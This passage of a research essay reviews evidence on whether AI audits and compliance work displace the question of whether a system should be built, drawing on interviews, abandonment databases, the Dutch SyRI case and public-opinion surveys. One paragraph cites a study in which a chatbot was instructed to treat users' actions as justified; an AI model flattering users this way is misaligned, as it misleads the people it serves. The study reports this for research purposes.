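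Buyers also create demand for checks. Several of the city employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues wanted outsiders to vet products for them, for example through a certification programme. A privacy manager said her department asked vendors for a standard measure of a model's accuracy but did not know what counted as a good result. She and others wanted clear thresholds. These employees distrusted vendors and were short of time. A certificate would help them reject bad products, but also let them approve a product without discussing whether the city needed it.

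### Numbers that win arguments

Technology companies run on targets such as revenue or monthly users, and Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff had to argue in the same terms. One intern's job was to find evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw strong enough evidence while he was there, so the company kept to its existing goals. When another interviewee recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%.

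Ali and colleagues observe that staff spent time trying to measure ethical outcomes that may not be measurable, when they could have been introducing practices likely to help. This is the closest the interviews come to showing that compliance work displaces other work. But the displaced work was not necessarily a debate about whether to build a system, and much of the pressure to measure came from the companies' own commercial targets.

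OpenAI's public language fits the same preference. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16. In 2024 alone, forms of the word "safe" appeared 687 times. Word counts are weak evidence here, because a company can decide not to build something for safety reasons without mentioning ethics.

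Measurable items can also help in court. Edelman's research on judges suggests that an employer with the right offices and procedures can defend itself more easily, even if nobody checks what they achieve. But the agencies studied by Kawakami and colleagues saw a danger in creating checkable records, and for some this was a reason not to build. Frontline workers feared that a lawyer would use a low risk score to argue for returning children to a home that staff knew was unsafe. Some leaders and developers said attorneys had advised them not to develop a decision-making tool because its outputs might be used against the agency in a lawsuit.

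An organisation that expects to be sued has reason to prefer documents about its procedures, such as staff training records, to documents about its results, such as the audits that some New York employers kept private.

### What happens to objections

Public bodies often invite residents to comment on a system. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the records of these consultations include comments that fit existing categories but leave out demands not to deploy the system. They analysed 22 documents about three cases and coded how each presented the public's views.

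One case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since 2016 to score families when someone reports possible child mistreatment. The county says in its published FAQ that it sought the community's input in various meetings, including six about the project. According to Pandey and Saxena, the "external stakeholders" in the county's process evaluation were officials, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. They found no document that listed the affected families as participants. In separate research, families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but the official documents did not record that objection. The ethical reviewers whom the county commissioned found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against "the most accurate predictive instrument", which makes accuracy the test of whether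 to use the tool at all.

Pandey and Saxena's evidence from Detroit is weaker. They quote Tawana Petty, an organiser who told the City Council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena say this turned her criticism into one preference that others could outweigh. But their source for the meeting is a local radio station's report, not the council's own record. The council also considered whether to keep the system and voted on it publicly, though the opponents lost.

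The researchers chose the study's three cases because each illustrated a different aspect of their theory. The study supports the view that official records can leave out objections to a system's existence, as Allegheny's did. It would take a broader sample to establish whether such omissions are usual.

### Where the law gave reviewers authority

Legal duties can also strengthen the people who ask whether to go ahead. The clearest example in the interviews is an official whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca. Her city required AI review as part of purchasing, and its policy did not accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions about performance. When a vendor gave that answer, she refused the purchase. In other cities, reviewers who got equally poor answers could not stop the sale. Rebecca's power came from a compliance rule, and without it she might have had to plead with colleagues,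 as ethics staff at technology companies do.

Existing rules also affected what employees thought to ask. Some cities already had privacy programmes or laws on police surveillance, and their staff applied the same approach to AI. One privacy specialist asked vendors whether people had consented to having their data used for training. Employees in cities without such policies spoke more favourably about AI for policing. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as local politics, but the pattern is evidence against the crowding-out claim.

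Oakland, California, went further with a surveillance ordinance that allows the City Council to approve a technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The council must consider whether to proceed before the city acquires anything. Getting the necessary information has been difficult. The commission's nine volunteers have no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had withheld documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena count Oakland as a partial exception to the pattern they describe, and credit residents who had organised to win legal powers outside the police department.

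Research on corporate privacy officers is divided. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in the United States and Europe. Many in the United States and Germany had real influence over company strategy, partly because vague laws and active regulators made their judgement valuable. Waldman also spoke to engineers and other employees, and found that little of this influence reached product design. Both findings could be accurate, since an officer may advise the chief executive but have no contact with the engineers.

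Some toolkit designers have tried to use compliance to raise broader questions. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes how British academics and an Italian AI company created a free web application for teams that must comply with the EU AI Act. The academics wanted it to go beyond the Act and draw on feminist, anti-racist and disability-rights work. For example, they proposed guidance on consulting a wide range of people and setting up a way for affected groups to complain. The designers rejected a box-ticking approach and aimed the application mainly at product managers, who oversee a project across several teams.

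The plan relies on the law to bring in users who would never open a toolkit about justice, which is a sensible response to the finding that practitioners rarely use ethics toolkits. It also means that most users will arrive with a high-risk system already planned or under way, and at the end they can download a PDF to document their compliance. A manager could use the application to reconsider a project or just to complete the paperwork, and only a study of its users could show which is more common.

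### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews can show that something happens and how, but not how often. Rebecca's account shows that a mandatory review can stop a purchase, and the ethics staff's accounts show how a reviewer's advice can go unheeded because of a launch date.

The main reason is that the people interviewed were not randomly selected. Kawakami and colleagues identified 19 suitable agencies, of which three took part, and contacts at those agencies determined which employees the researchers met. Johnson and colleagues found cities through their professional networks, and their sample leaned towards large ones. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may make companies look worse than they are if frustrated employees were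 keener to talk, or better if the most restrictive companies kept their staff silent. Nobody can tell from the interviews which effect was larger.

People also describe events from their own position. An ethics specialist may remember a cancelled review as cowardice, while the product manager remembers it as a sensible decision about priorities. Pandey and Saxena chose to study documents partly because officials may sincerely believe they consulted the public, but that belief is not evidence of what the official record preserved.

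None of these studies compares similar organisations with and without compliance work, so they cannot measure crowding out. Late reviews, weak authority and secretive vendors would all make it harder to ask whether an AI system should be built, even without audits.

Some of the missing counts may already exist in city offices. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues runs its AI reviews through a central purchasing system, and an employee there was fairly confident that the system catches any AI the city tries to buy. If the system keeps old requests, the city could count how many it refused and at what stage. The count would still leave out proposals employees never submitted because they expected a refusal.

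## Records of AI systems abandoned or never built

Few organisations count the AI proposals they refuse, but researchers have collected publicly known cases of organisations abandoning AI systems. These cases help to explain what stops a system and whether audits are among the causes.

### The reasons organisations gave

Chappidi and Singh compiled a list of possible reasons for abandoning an AI system from about 160 papers, reports and news articles, then looked for those reasons in real cases. They found most of the cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that describes the organisation's response for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and got 143 entries. They removed cases that did not involve AI, and cases in which the organisation had only updated the system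 or later brought it back, which left 91 abandoned systems.

Organisations abandoned 77 of the 91 systems after deployment, and only about 5% at the proposal stage. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 cases.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that their organisations had continued but that they thought should have been dropped. The survey column below covers all 17. Some of the database counts in the paper's text differ from those in its summary table, and in those cases the table's figure follows in parentheses.

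| Reason | Database cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people outside the project team | 48 (45) | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 (37) | 1 |
| Problems during development | 26 (23) | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational reasons | 3 (10) | 9 |

The practitioners mostly abandoned systems for practical reasons. Teams dropped six of the 12 systems while still defining the problem or collecting data, and only one system had clearly reached deployment. One team, for example, gave up a plan to identify high-risk labour operations at sea, where reliable examples of offending vessels were hard to obtain. Teams like this consider whether a system can work, which is part of deciding whether it should be built, but they seldom reported stopping because the purpose was wrong.

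Most respondents had no formal process for deciding whether to build. Chappidi and Singh link this to a shortage of guidance, since most ethics toolkits start from a system already in development. One respondent warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might make up some of those details. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the project continued.

The survey is small and its respondents volunteered through professional networks, but the contrast with the database is too large to ignore. Journalists and campaigners report systems that hurt people, while a team that abandons a system for lack of data has no reason to tell anyone.

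### How a campaign ends a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. When the paper was written, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems and were still using the other 16.

The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped phases or went back to earlier ones:

1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it may cause harm.
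2. Diagnosis: critics investigate how it works and how its owners chose it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
4. Dialogue: the owners respond, often by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owners or a public authority repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone.
6. Death: the owners stop using it and deal, or fail to deal, with its effects.

Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing system for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then found through a records request that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods it was policing. The city eventually dropped the system.

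Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that affected whether and how quickly a system was abandoned. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. Public notice, press coverage and access for independent auditors helped critics. It also helped when owners clearly stated what they wanted from the system, because critics could then dispute the aim itself. Systems on which other work depended were harder to remove. When American courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people.

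The remaining factor was the law. Explicit bans took much less time than lawsuits under older statutes. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to get a settlement. Every ban in these cases prohibited using a technology, not developing it.

These factors are plausible, but Johnson and colleagues chose the 40 cases for variety and good documentation, so the cases cannot show how much each factor matters. The researchers also defined abandonment as a response to harm, which excludes most of what the practitioners described to Chappidi and Singh.

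### Audits among the causes

Johnson and colleagues call large independent audits "a highly effective tool" for getting AI systems abandoned. Their main example is Gender Shades, which measured how accurate commercial face analysis software was for people of different skin colours and sexes. Many organisations cited it when they suspended their sale or use of face recognition. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers tested an algorithm for allocating home care before the state had introduced it. Nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that the researchers could estimate who would lose help.

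In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) examined 61 systems that public bodies in Western countries had cancelled, paused or banned, and counted the causes, allowing for several per case. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. A critical review by a government body contributed to 12, and the press had also criticised the system in almost all of those.

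Audits and reviews are therefore among the causes of abandonment, but they are seldom the only cause. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud and Australia's robodebt scheme both continued for years despite critical government reviews. An audit can also lead to repair instead of abandonment. After outside researchers exposed the flaws in Epic's sepsis prediction tool, the company overhauled it and kept selling it.

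The clearest case of an evaluation ending a system comes from the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where police began trying out PRECOBS, a program for predicting burglaries, in 2015. The state invited independent evaluators to assess the trial, and their findings informed its decision in 2019 not to keep the program. Officials had not committed to adopting PRECOBS, so a disappointing result could affect their decision. Redden and colleagues recommend this approach to other governments. The evaluation could establish whether PRECOBS was worth having, but it didn't address whether police should direct patrols by forecast at all, and a better program might have passed.

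According to Chappidi and Singh, an Italian algorithm that assigned teachers to schools was abandoned because its developers lacked the expertise to build it properly, so nobody could evaluate it. An Italian audit report had described it as "bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented".

In these cases, the people examining the system chose what to look for, or the organisation wanted to know whether to continue. Neither is true of a bias audit under New York's hiring law. The records are good evidence that an audit can help stop a system, but weak evidence that the audits companies buy for compliance usually do.

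### The Dutch court case

The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, closely resembled the invented benefits office. Public bodies pooled up to 17 categories of data on residents, including their work, taxes, housing and benefits. The software awarded points for each sign of possible fraud and flagged scores above a fixed threshold as potential hits. Analysts at a government inspectorate checked the hits and reported the most suspicious to the agencies. A report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned. The government kept the risk model secret so people could not adapt their behaviour to it.

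Objections began before the system was called SyRI. In 2005 officials started comparing water consumption with housing records in 65 municipalities to check how people on social assistance were living. When the data protection authority criticised the project, officials responded by moving the data matching into a separate environment they called the "black box". The government later drafted a law for SyRI. The Council of State, which advises on bills, found its purpose broad and vague, according to advice published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In May 2014 the Council also objected to the range of personal data, according to the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2014). These objections were mainly to SyRI's scope.

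Parliament's adoption of the scheme attracted little attention, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that later sued. Public debate grew after the groups announced their case, which they filed in March 2018. In early 2019 residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested against a SyRI project there, and the mayor stopped it because he doubted its legal basis. That June the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not caught a single fraudster.

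In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. But the judges agreed with the government on much of the question of whether such a system should be built. They accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a pressing social need, and held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. The claimants had proposed stricter checks when people applied for benefits, but the judges held that the claimants had not shown such checks would make SyRI unnecessary.

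The law failed because its safeguards were inadequate. Without access to the risk model, nobody could verify that it did not single out poor people or immigrants. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand. The government had argued that it did not need a data protection impact assessment for each project because it had carried one out when preparing the law. The judges did not accept this without further explanation, particularly as there had been only five projects since the law took effect.

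The ruling therefore did not reject SyRI's purpose, and a better-drafted law might have survived. The OpenGlobalRights commentary *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* called it "somewhat disappointing" that the court had accepted the need for fraud detection so readily.

SyRI ended partly because a court removed its legal basis, but agencies had already nearly stopped using it. In a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), the responsible state secretary, Tamara van Ark, wrote that no projects were running and no agency had requested one for some time. She would not appeal the judgment, partly because SyRI had not proved itself effective, but she wanted to develop a new instrument.

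### Protest and cost

Protest ended a British grading algorithm much faster. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting exams, the authorities used an algorithm to standardise teachers' estimated grades. Students protested in the streets after receiving their results, and the exam boards replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' assessments. The students had advantages that people scored by SyRI lacked: they knew an algorithm had affected them, they all found out at about the same time, and an alternative set of grades was available.

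Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, objected when their landlord planned to install face recognition at the entrances. They worked with a legal group and protested on the pavement outside, and the landlord dropped the plan. Because they had heard about the system before it was installed, they could argue over whether to have it at all.

Cost can also end a system that critics consider harmful. Stanford researchers released a language model called Alpaca in 2023, and critics soon complained that it spread misinformation. When the researchers took it offline, a Stanford spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that opponents of a system may therefore have more success by pointing out its costs, including possible lawsuits and investigations.

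A drawback of this tactic is that an organisation that stops only to save money may resume when the price falls. Several of the practitioners expected to return to their abandoned projects, one when there was "more time". In three cases they reported that buying a system was cheaper or easier than building one, so abandoning the project did not mean deciding against using such a system.

### Systems that come back

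A product rarely ends when one customer abandons it. Palo Alto and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, but its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and has continued to maintain versions of the software.

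A system that has been stopped can also return in the same place or continue elsewhere. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed testing in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh excluded many such cases because nobody had really abandoned the systems.

The groups that defeated SyRI believe it also returned. Soon after the ruling, the government proposed a law on sharing data between public and private bodies, which Privacy First and its allies called a bigger successor. Four years later, the SyRI-coalitie's *Brief SyRI coalitie inzake voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) warned that partners could pool suspicions and entire blacklists as well as facts. The law took effect in March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands'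 *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it sets strict conditions for four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets. "Successor" describes the law's method of pooling data more accurately than its purpose, since SyRI looked mainly for benefit and tax fraud.

A court defeat for one system can also make other organisations reconsider theirs. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems after the judgment, and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of similar local systems.

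### What abandoned systems leave behind

Even a system that is abandoned for good can keep affecting people. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists six things that may remain: damaged trust, unresolved responsibility, lost staff skills, distorted records, work routines built around the system, and lasting disadvantage for the people it harmed.

His best-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which people often confuse with SyRI. Johnson and colleagues appear to mix them up when they write that the court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents. The judges made no such finding. The tax authority used a separate algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag suspicious childcare claims, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from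 them. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the algorithm had gone out of use, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

There is much less evidence about companies. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from past hiring to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. No independent auditor had examined the tool. Frimpong suspects that it influenced how recruiters worked afterwards, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

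Organisations rarely revisit the decisions an abandoned system helped them make. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, employers did not reconsider rejected CVs and agencies did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. Asking whether a system should be built is therefore more useful before deployment than after, because withdrawing the system does little for people who have already lost money or care.

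Frimpong's remedy is another form of compliance work. He proposes that organisations withdrawing a system complete a checklist and provide evidence that an auditor can inspect. The organisations would keep a record of the decisions the system affected, let people contest those decisions, and name someone responsible for repairing the damage.

### The refusals nobody records

Redden and colleagues found 61 cases, of which only three ended during investigation or development and 31 ended after the system was in use. An idea that a manager rejects at the first meeting has no users, victims or press coverage, and often has no name. Companies sometimes announce their own restraint, such as frontier developers' delays, but they choose which decisions to publicise.

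This gap makes the records a poor test of the crowding-out claim. Suppose organisations consider 1,000 systems a year and reject 600 of them in early meetings. Of the 400 they build, one in 20 causes a public scandal, and organisations withdraw a fifth of those. An incident database would gain 20 scandals and four abandonments a year, but none of the 600 early rejections.

Now suppose that compliance work makes people less willing to object early, so that they reject only 400 ideas and build 600. At the same rates, the database would gain 30 scandals and six abandonments. Recorded abandonments would rise by half, even though organisations were rejecting far fewer ideas. A fifth of scandals would still end in abandonment, so a researcher with only the database could not detect the change. If compliance costs instead led organisations to reject more ideas early, recorded abandonments would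 fall, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that organisations had become less willing to stop projects.

The individual cases are more useful for understanding how crowding out might happen. SyRI best supports the claim because the government used one completed assessment as a reason not to assess each new project. But legal requirements also stopped SyRI, since the court struck it down for lacking transparency and independent review.

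The survey suggests causes other than compliance. Legal concerns contributed to only one of the 17 cases. The client who insisted on AI for its leases simply wanted AI, and there is no sign that an audit had reassured it. Respondents were more willing to describe projects that had continued than ones their organisations had dropped, so surveys probably miss some refusals too.

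## What surveys and experiments show

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 people in the United States what would happen if nobody built a particular AI application, a question most compliance reviews leave out. They recruited participants through an online research platform, aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups, so the sample was diverse but not nationally representative.

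Each participant read a description of a general-purpose AI system and chose the task they thought it would change most. They described and rated the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if someone misused the AI, and the harm if it performed badly. Then they imagined that AI was banned from the task, or never developed for it, and rated the benefits and harms of that too. Finally, they said whether the application should be developed.

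Of the participants, 83% said the application should be developed. They had picked the applications themselves, which probably favoured a yes. The wording may also have favoured a yes, because the final question, as Mun and colleagues summarise it, mentioned "the harms of it not being developed" but not the benefits.

The ratings for not developing the application predicted people's answers best. The standardised coefficients were 0.27 for the harm of not developing it and −0.20 for the benefit of not developing it, compared with 0.16 for the benefit of developing it. The coefficients for the two kinds of harm from developing it, −0.08 and −0.12, were too small to distinguish from zero, although impact assessments usually concentrate on these harms.

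This is only a correlation, and people may have chosen ratings to fit an opinion they already held. Of those who rejected their own application, 55% had said at the start that the general technology should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants.

### Which uses people would refuse

A later survey, *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), gave 197 people short, prewritten descriptions of AI systems. About half judged five systems that would do a person's job, and the rest judged five that would help with personal health. For each system, they answered "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?" and said whether they would use it. The percentages below are converted from the paper's averages.

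| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| IT support | 83% | 89% |
| Personal health research | 89% | 80% |
| Healthy food swaps | 90% | 79% |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |

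IT support was among the more popular systems, so people were not simply objecting to the automation of jobs. They also distinguished between what they wanted for themselves and what others should be free to build. More than half of those who judged the telemarketer said they would not use it, but 63% thought it should be developed.

The answers also depended on who was asked. Participants who were not men were about 15 percentage points less likely to approve of a system, after adjusting for other characteristics. Frequent users of generative AI were more favourable, and people who scored higher on questions about AI ethics were less favourable. A company that draws its reviewers from enthusiastic users may therefore hear fewer objections than it would from the people its system affects.

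*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) also covers hiring and benefits. The average acceptability rating was 2.73 for "Allowing AI to make hiring decisions without human review" and 3.59 for "Using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits and services". Some of the gap may come from the wording, because the hiring item rules out human review and the benefits item does not mention it. The ratings therefore do not show that people object more to HireVue's purpose than to the benefits office's.

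### "Never" and "not until"

A yes-or-no survey question about accepting an AI system groups people who would never accept it with people who would accept it once someone had proved it safe. An auditor could satisfy only the second group.

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence about what would change their minds about an AI system. People who had approved of a system said when it should not be developed, and those who had rejected it said when it should. Of the answers, 53% mentioned how well the system functioned, including its accuracy, bias and privacy, 40% mentioned how people would use it, and 36% mentioned its effects on society. An answer could count in more than one category. Only 7% fell into a remaining category that included people who would not change their minds.

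For many participants, approval depended on facts that an auditor could check. This supports the defenders of auditing, though the sentence called for a condition, so some people whose real answer was "never" may have given one anyway. The figures are also approximate because a language model sorted the answers. In another version of the paper, *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), a different model sorted the same participants' answers and classified 32% as mentioning use and 42% as mentioning effects on society.

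Some of the conditions were outside the scope of any ordinary audit. One participant approved of the AI teacher but would reject it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Others gave reasons of principle, such as a belief that children need human contact. Such reasons appeared in 30% of answers about the AI teacher, a higher share than for any other system. People who gave them were about 23 percentage points less likely to approve of a system, with other features of their answers held constant.

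Wording matters at least as much for very advanced AI. In the 2024 survey, Mun and colleagues described a system five to ten years away that had "expert-level knowledge or even better", solved problems creatively and could connect to other devices, and 85% of participants thought it should exist. The description listed abilities and no dangers, and the answers are now at least two years old. They are poor evidence that the public would accept superhuman AI, but they show how favourable a response a neutral-sounding description can get. Public statements calling for a halt to superintelligence are biased the other way, because only people who agree sign them.

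A useful poll on superhuman AI would offer "never", "not until it is proven safe", "only under strict rules" and "now" as separate answers. If a pollster combined the first two, a majority for delay could look like a majority for a permanent ban. "Proven safe" is also ambiguous, because one respondent may mean an auditor's certificate and another a standard of proof that no developer could meet.

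### Whether reflection changes the answer

If people tend to approve of AI because nobody reminds them that not building it is an option, a reminder should change some minds. Mun and colleagues tested this in a second survey, reported in an appendix to *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. About 200 new participants each judged one of the ten systems. They then listed the benefits of developing it, the harms from misuse and failure, and the benefits and harms of not developing it, before answering the original question again.

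Mun and colleagues "saw almost no effect" from reflection. The main exception was the lifestyle coach, whose approval fell by the equivalent of a net four of its 20 judges switching from yes to no. That could easily be chance. The researchers reported four significant results, but if they ran all 60 comparisons (ten systems on six measures of opinion), about three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if reflection did nothing.

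This result counts against a simple version of the crowding-out claim. If prompting people to consider not building barely changes their answers, then failing to prompt them may not change much either. But the survey was a weak test. Participants had given an answer minutes earlier and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. The first question had also asked whether the system should be developed, so everyone was aware from the start that not building it was an option. In an organisation, crowding out would more likely mean that nobody raised the question.

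The survey also had no control group of people who answered twice without the exercise in between. Some people answer differently when asked the same question again, so the exercise may not have caused even the few changes that appeared.

An unchanged average can also hide people who switched in opposite directions. All of this took minutes, whereas citizens' assemblies allow people to hear evidence and argue with one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a study of attitudes to public policy, one participant's agreement with a policy stayed at 5 after AI-guided reflection, then fell to 4 after a group discussion. This is a single case, but a survey that ended after the private reflection would have missed the change.

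### Labels and assessment documents

Several experiments have tested compliance documents, but mostly for how well people understand and use them. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a short card that sets out a system's purpose, benefits and risks in plain language. The 235 participants included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public who matched the American population by age, sex and race. Each received either the card or a full impact assessment report, and wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

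A good email can argue for either side, so neither speed nor quality shows whether the document made people more willing to go ahead. The share of opposing emails in each group would be better evidence. But both groups had some kind of assessment, so even that comparison could not show the effect of having an assessment rather than none.

The card includes a space for the system's certifications, so researchers could easily use it to test the effect of an audit seal. They could give some people a card that lists a certificate and others the same card with the space left blank. If the first group approved of more systems, including those whose purpose the certificate did not cover, the seal would be discouraging people from asking whether a system should be built, even though the auditor had never examined that question.

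In an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, summarised by Bogucka and colleagues, non-experts found a long document about an AI model harder to understand than a short one, but the short one reduced their trust in the AI. This is a hint that more paperwork may reassure people who cannot follow it. The effect was small, though, and trusting a system is different from agreeing that someone should build it.

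In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues filled in their template for an AI system meant to improve company meetings by monitoring employees' behaviour. Eight AI practitioners and five compliance experts then rated the report on how complete and broad it was, and how well it could be adapted to other uses and readers. The average ratings were all about four out of five. A report can earn these ratings even if the company should not be monitoring its staff in meetings.

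Participants did expect to use the template while designing systems as well as just before release, which would leave more time to reconsider a project. But what they expected to do is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Bogucka and colleagues say that few designers of such templates publish any evaluation, so there is little evidence that the templates are effective. They cite one study in which students role-played members of an organisation and used three different templates. The choice of template affected how risky the students thought an AI system was and whom they held responsible for possible harm, though judging a system to be risky is not the same as deciding to stop it.

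Perceptions and behaviour can also diverge. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Warning labels changed their opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. The result may not apply to seals of approval, which have the opposite purpose, but anyone testing a seal has reason to record what people choose as well as what they think of the system.

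### Giving teams a way to say no

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied something closer to a real decision about what to build. They put 15 professionals who had worked on AI projects into four teams and asked them to act as colleagues at a fictional education company. The teams considered six ideas, including software to evaluate teachers, a career adviser and a system that monitored pupils' faces and eyes for signs of cheating in exams.

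Each person answered 15 questions about an idea's value, technical feasibility, costs and possible harms, then marked it as a "Keeper", a "Maybe" or a "Show-stopper". The team then placed it on a chart of risk against benefit. All four teams put the teacher evaluation and the exam monitoring in the high-risk, low-benefit corner. They expected the teacher evaluation to be costly and unreliable, and thought its risks to teachers far outweighed the money it might bring in. The recruitment notice had not mentioned ethics, so the researchers had not simply attracted people looking for ethical problems.

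This is evidence that people can still reject an idea when they use a structured form, provided the form allows it. Participants also wanted to add a question about legal restrictions such as privacy law, because these affect a system's cost and feasibility. They saw compliance as another reason to examine a project early.

But the workshops had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many ideas the same people would have rejected in an ordinary meeting. The researchers had also deliberately included some risky ideas, drawing on the incident database that Chappidi and Singh later searched for abandoned systems. Participants had little time to consider each idea, with about five minutes alone and then a little over three minutes of team discussion.

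Participants often tried to fix a doubtful idea instead of dropping it. One suggested turning the essay-marking system into a tool that showed teachers sample essays for comparison. The fictional company faced no audit, so this tendency, which critics attribute to compliance, may have other sources, including the habits of people who build things for a living.

Comparing several ideas at once may itself have made the teams more critical. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw a single design rated it more highly and were more hesitant to criticise it than people who saw several. Auditors and compliance teams usually examine one system at a time. If the same tendency applies to them, they may be too generous for a reason unrelated to their checklist, and adding a non-AI alternative to the review might help.

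### A direct test

None of these studies tests the crowding-out claim directly, because none compares the decisions of people who do compliance work with those of similar people who do none. A direct test would randomly assign teams of professionals to three groups. For each proposed AI system, the first group would complete a compliance checklist, the second would review whether the system should be built, and the third would receive only the proposal. All the teams would have the same amount of time and would then decide whether to build the system.

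Some of the proposals should be sound, since a team could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting all of them. The unfit ones should have different flaws. One might promise a prediction it can't make, another might work but serve an unacceptable purpose, and another might do worse than a cheap alternative without AI. An independent panel would have to classify the proposals beforehand, and people would disagree most about which purposes are acceptable.

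The main result would be the share of unfit proposals that each group refused. If the checklist teams refused a smaller share than the teams with no review, the checklist would have crowded out the question of whether to build. If the two groups refused the same share, the checklist would have left out the question without suppressing it. A high refusal rate among the teams that reviewed whether to build would show that such a review works, but not whether checklists make teams less likely to refuse. Recordings of the discussions could show whether anybody raised the possibility of not building, and when.

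The experiment would need far more people than Jung and colleagues had. Suppose that teams with no review refuse 40% of unfit proposals and checklist teams refuse 25%. Researchers would need about 150 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Decisions by the same team tend to resemble one another, so the experiment would need more than 150 per group. If each team judged four unfit proposals and the correlation among its decisions was 0.2, the experiment would need about 60 teams per group, or 180 across the three groups.

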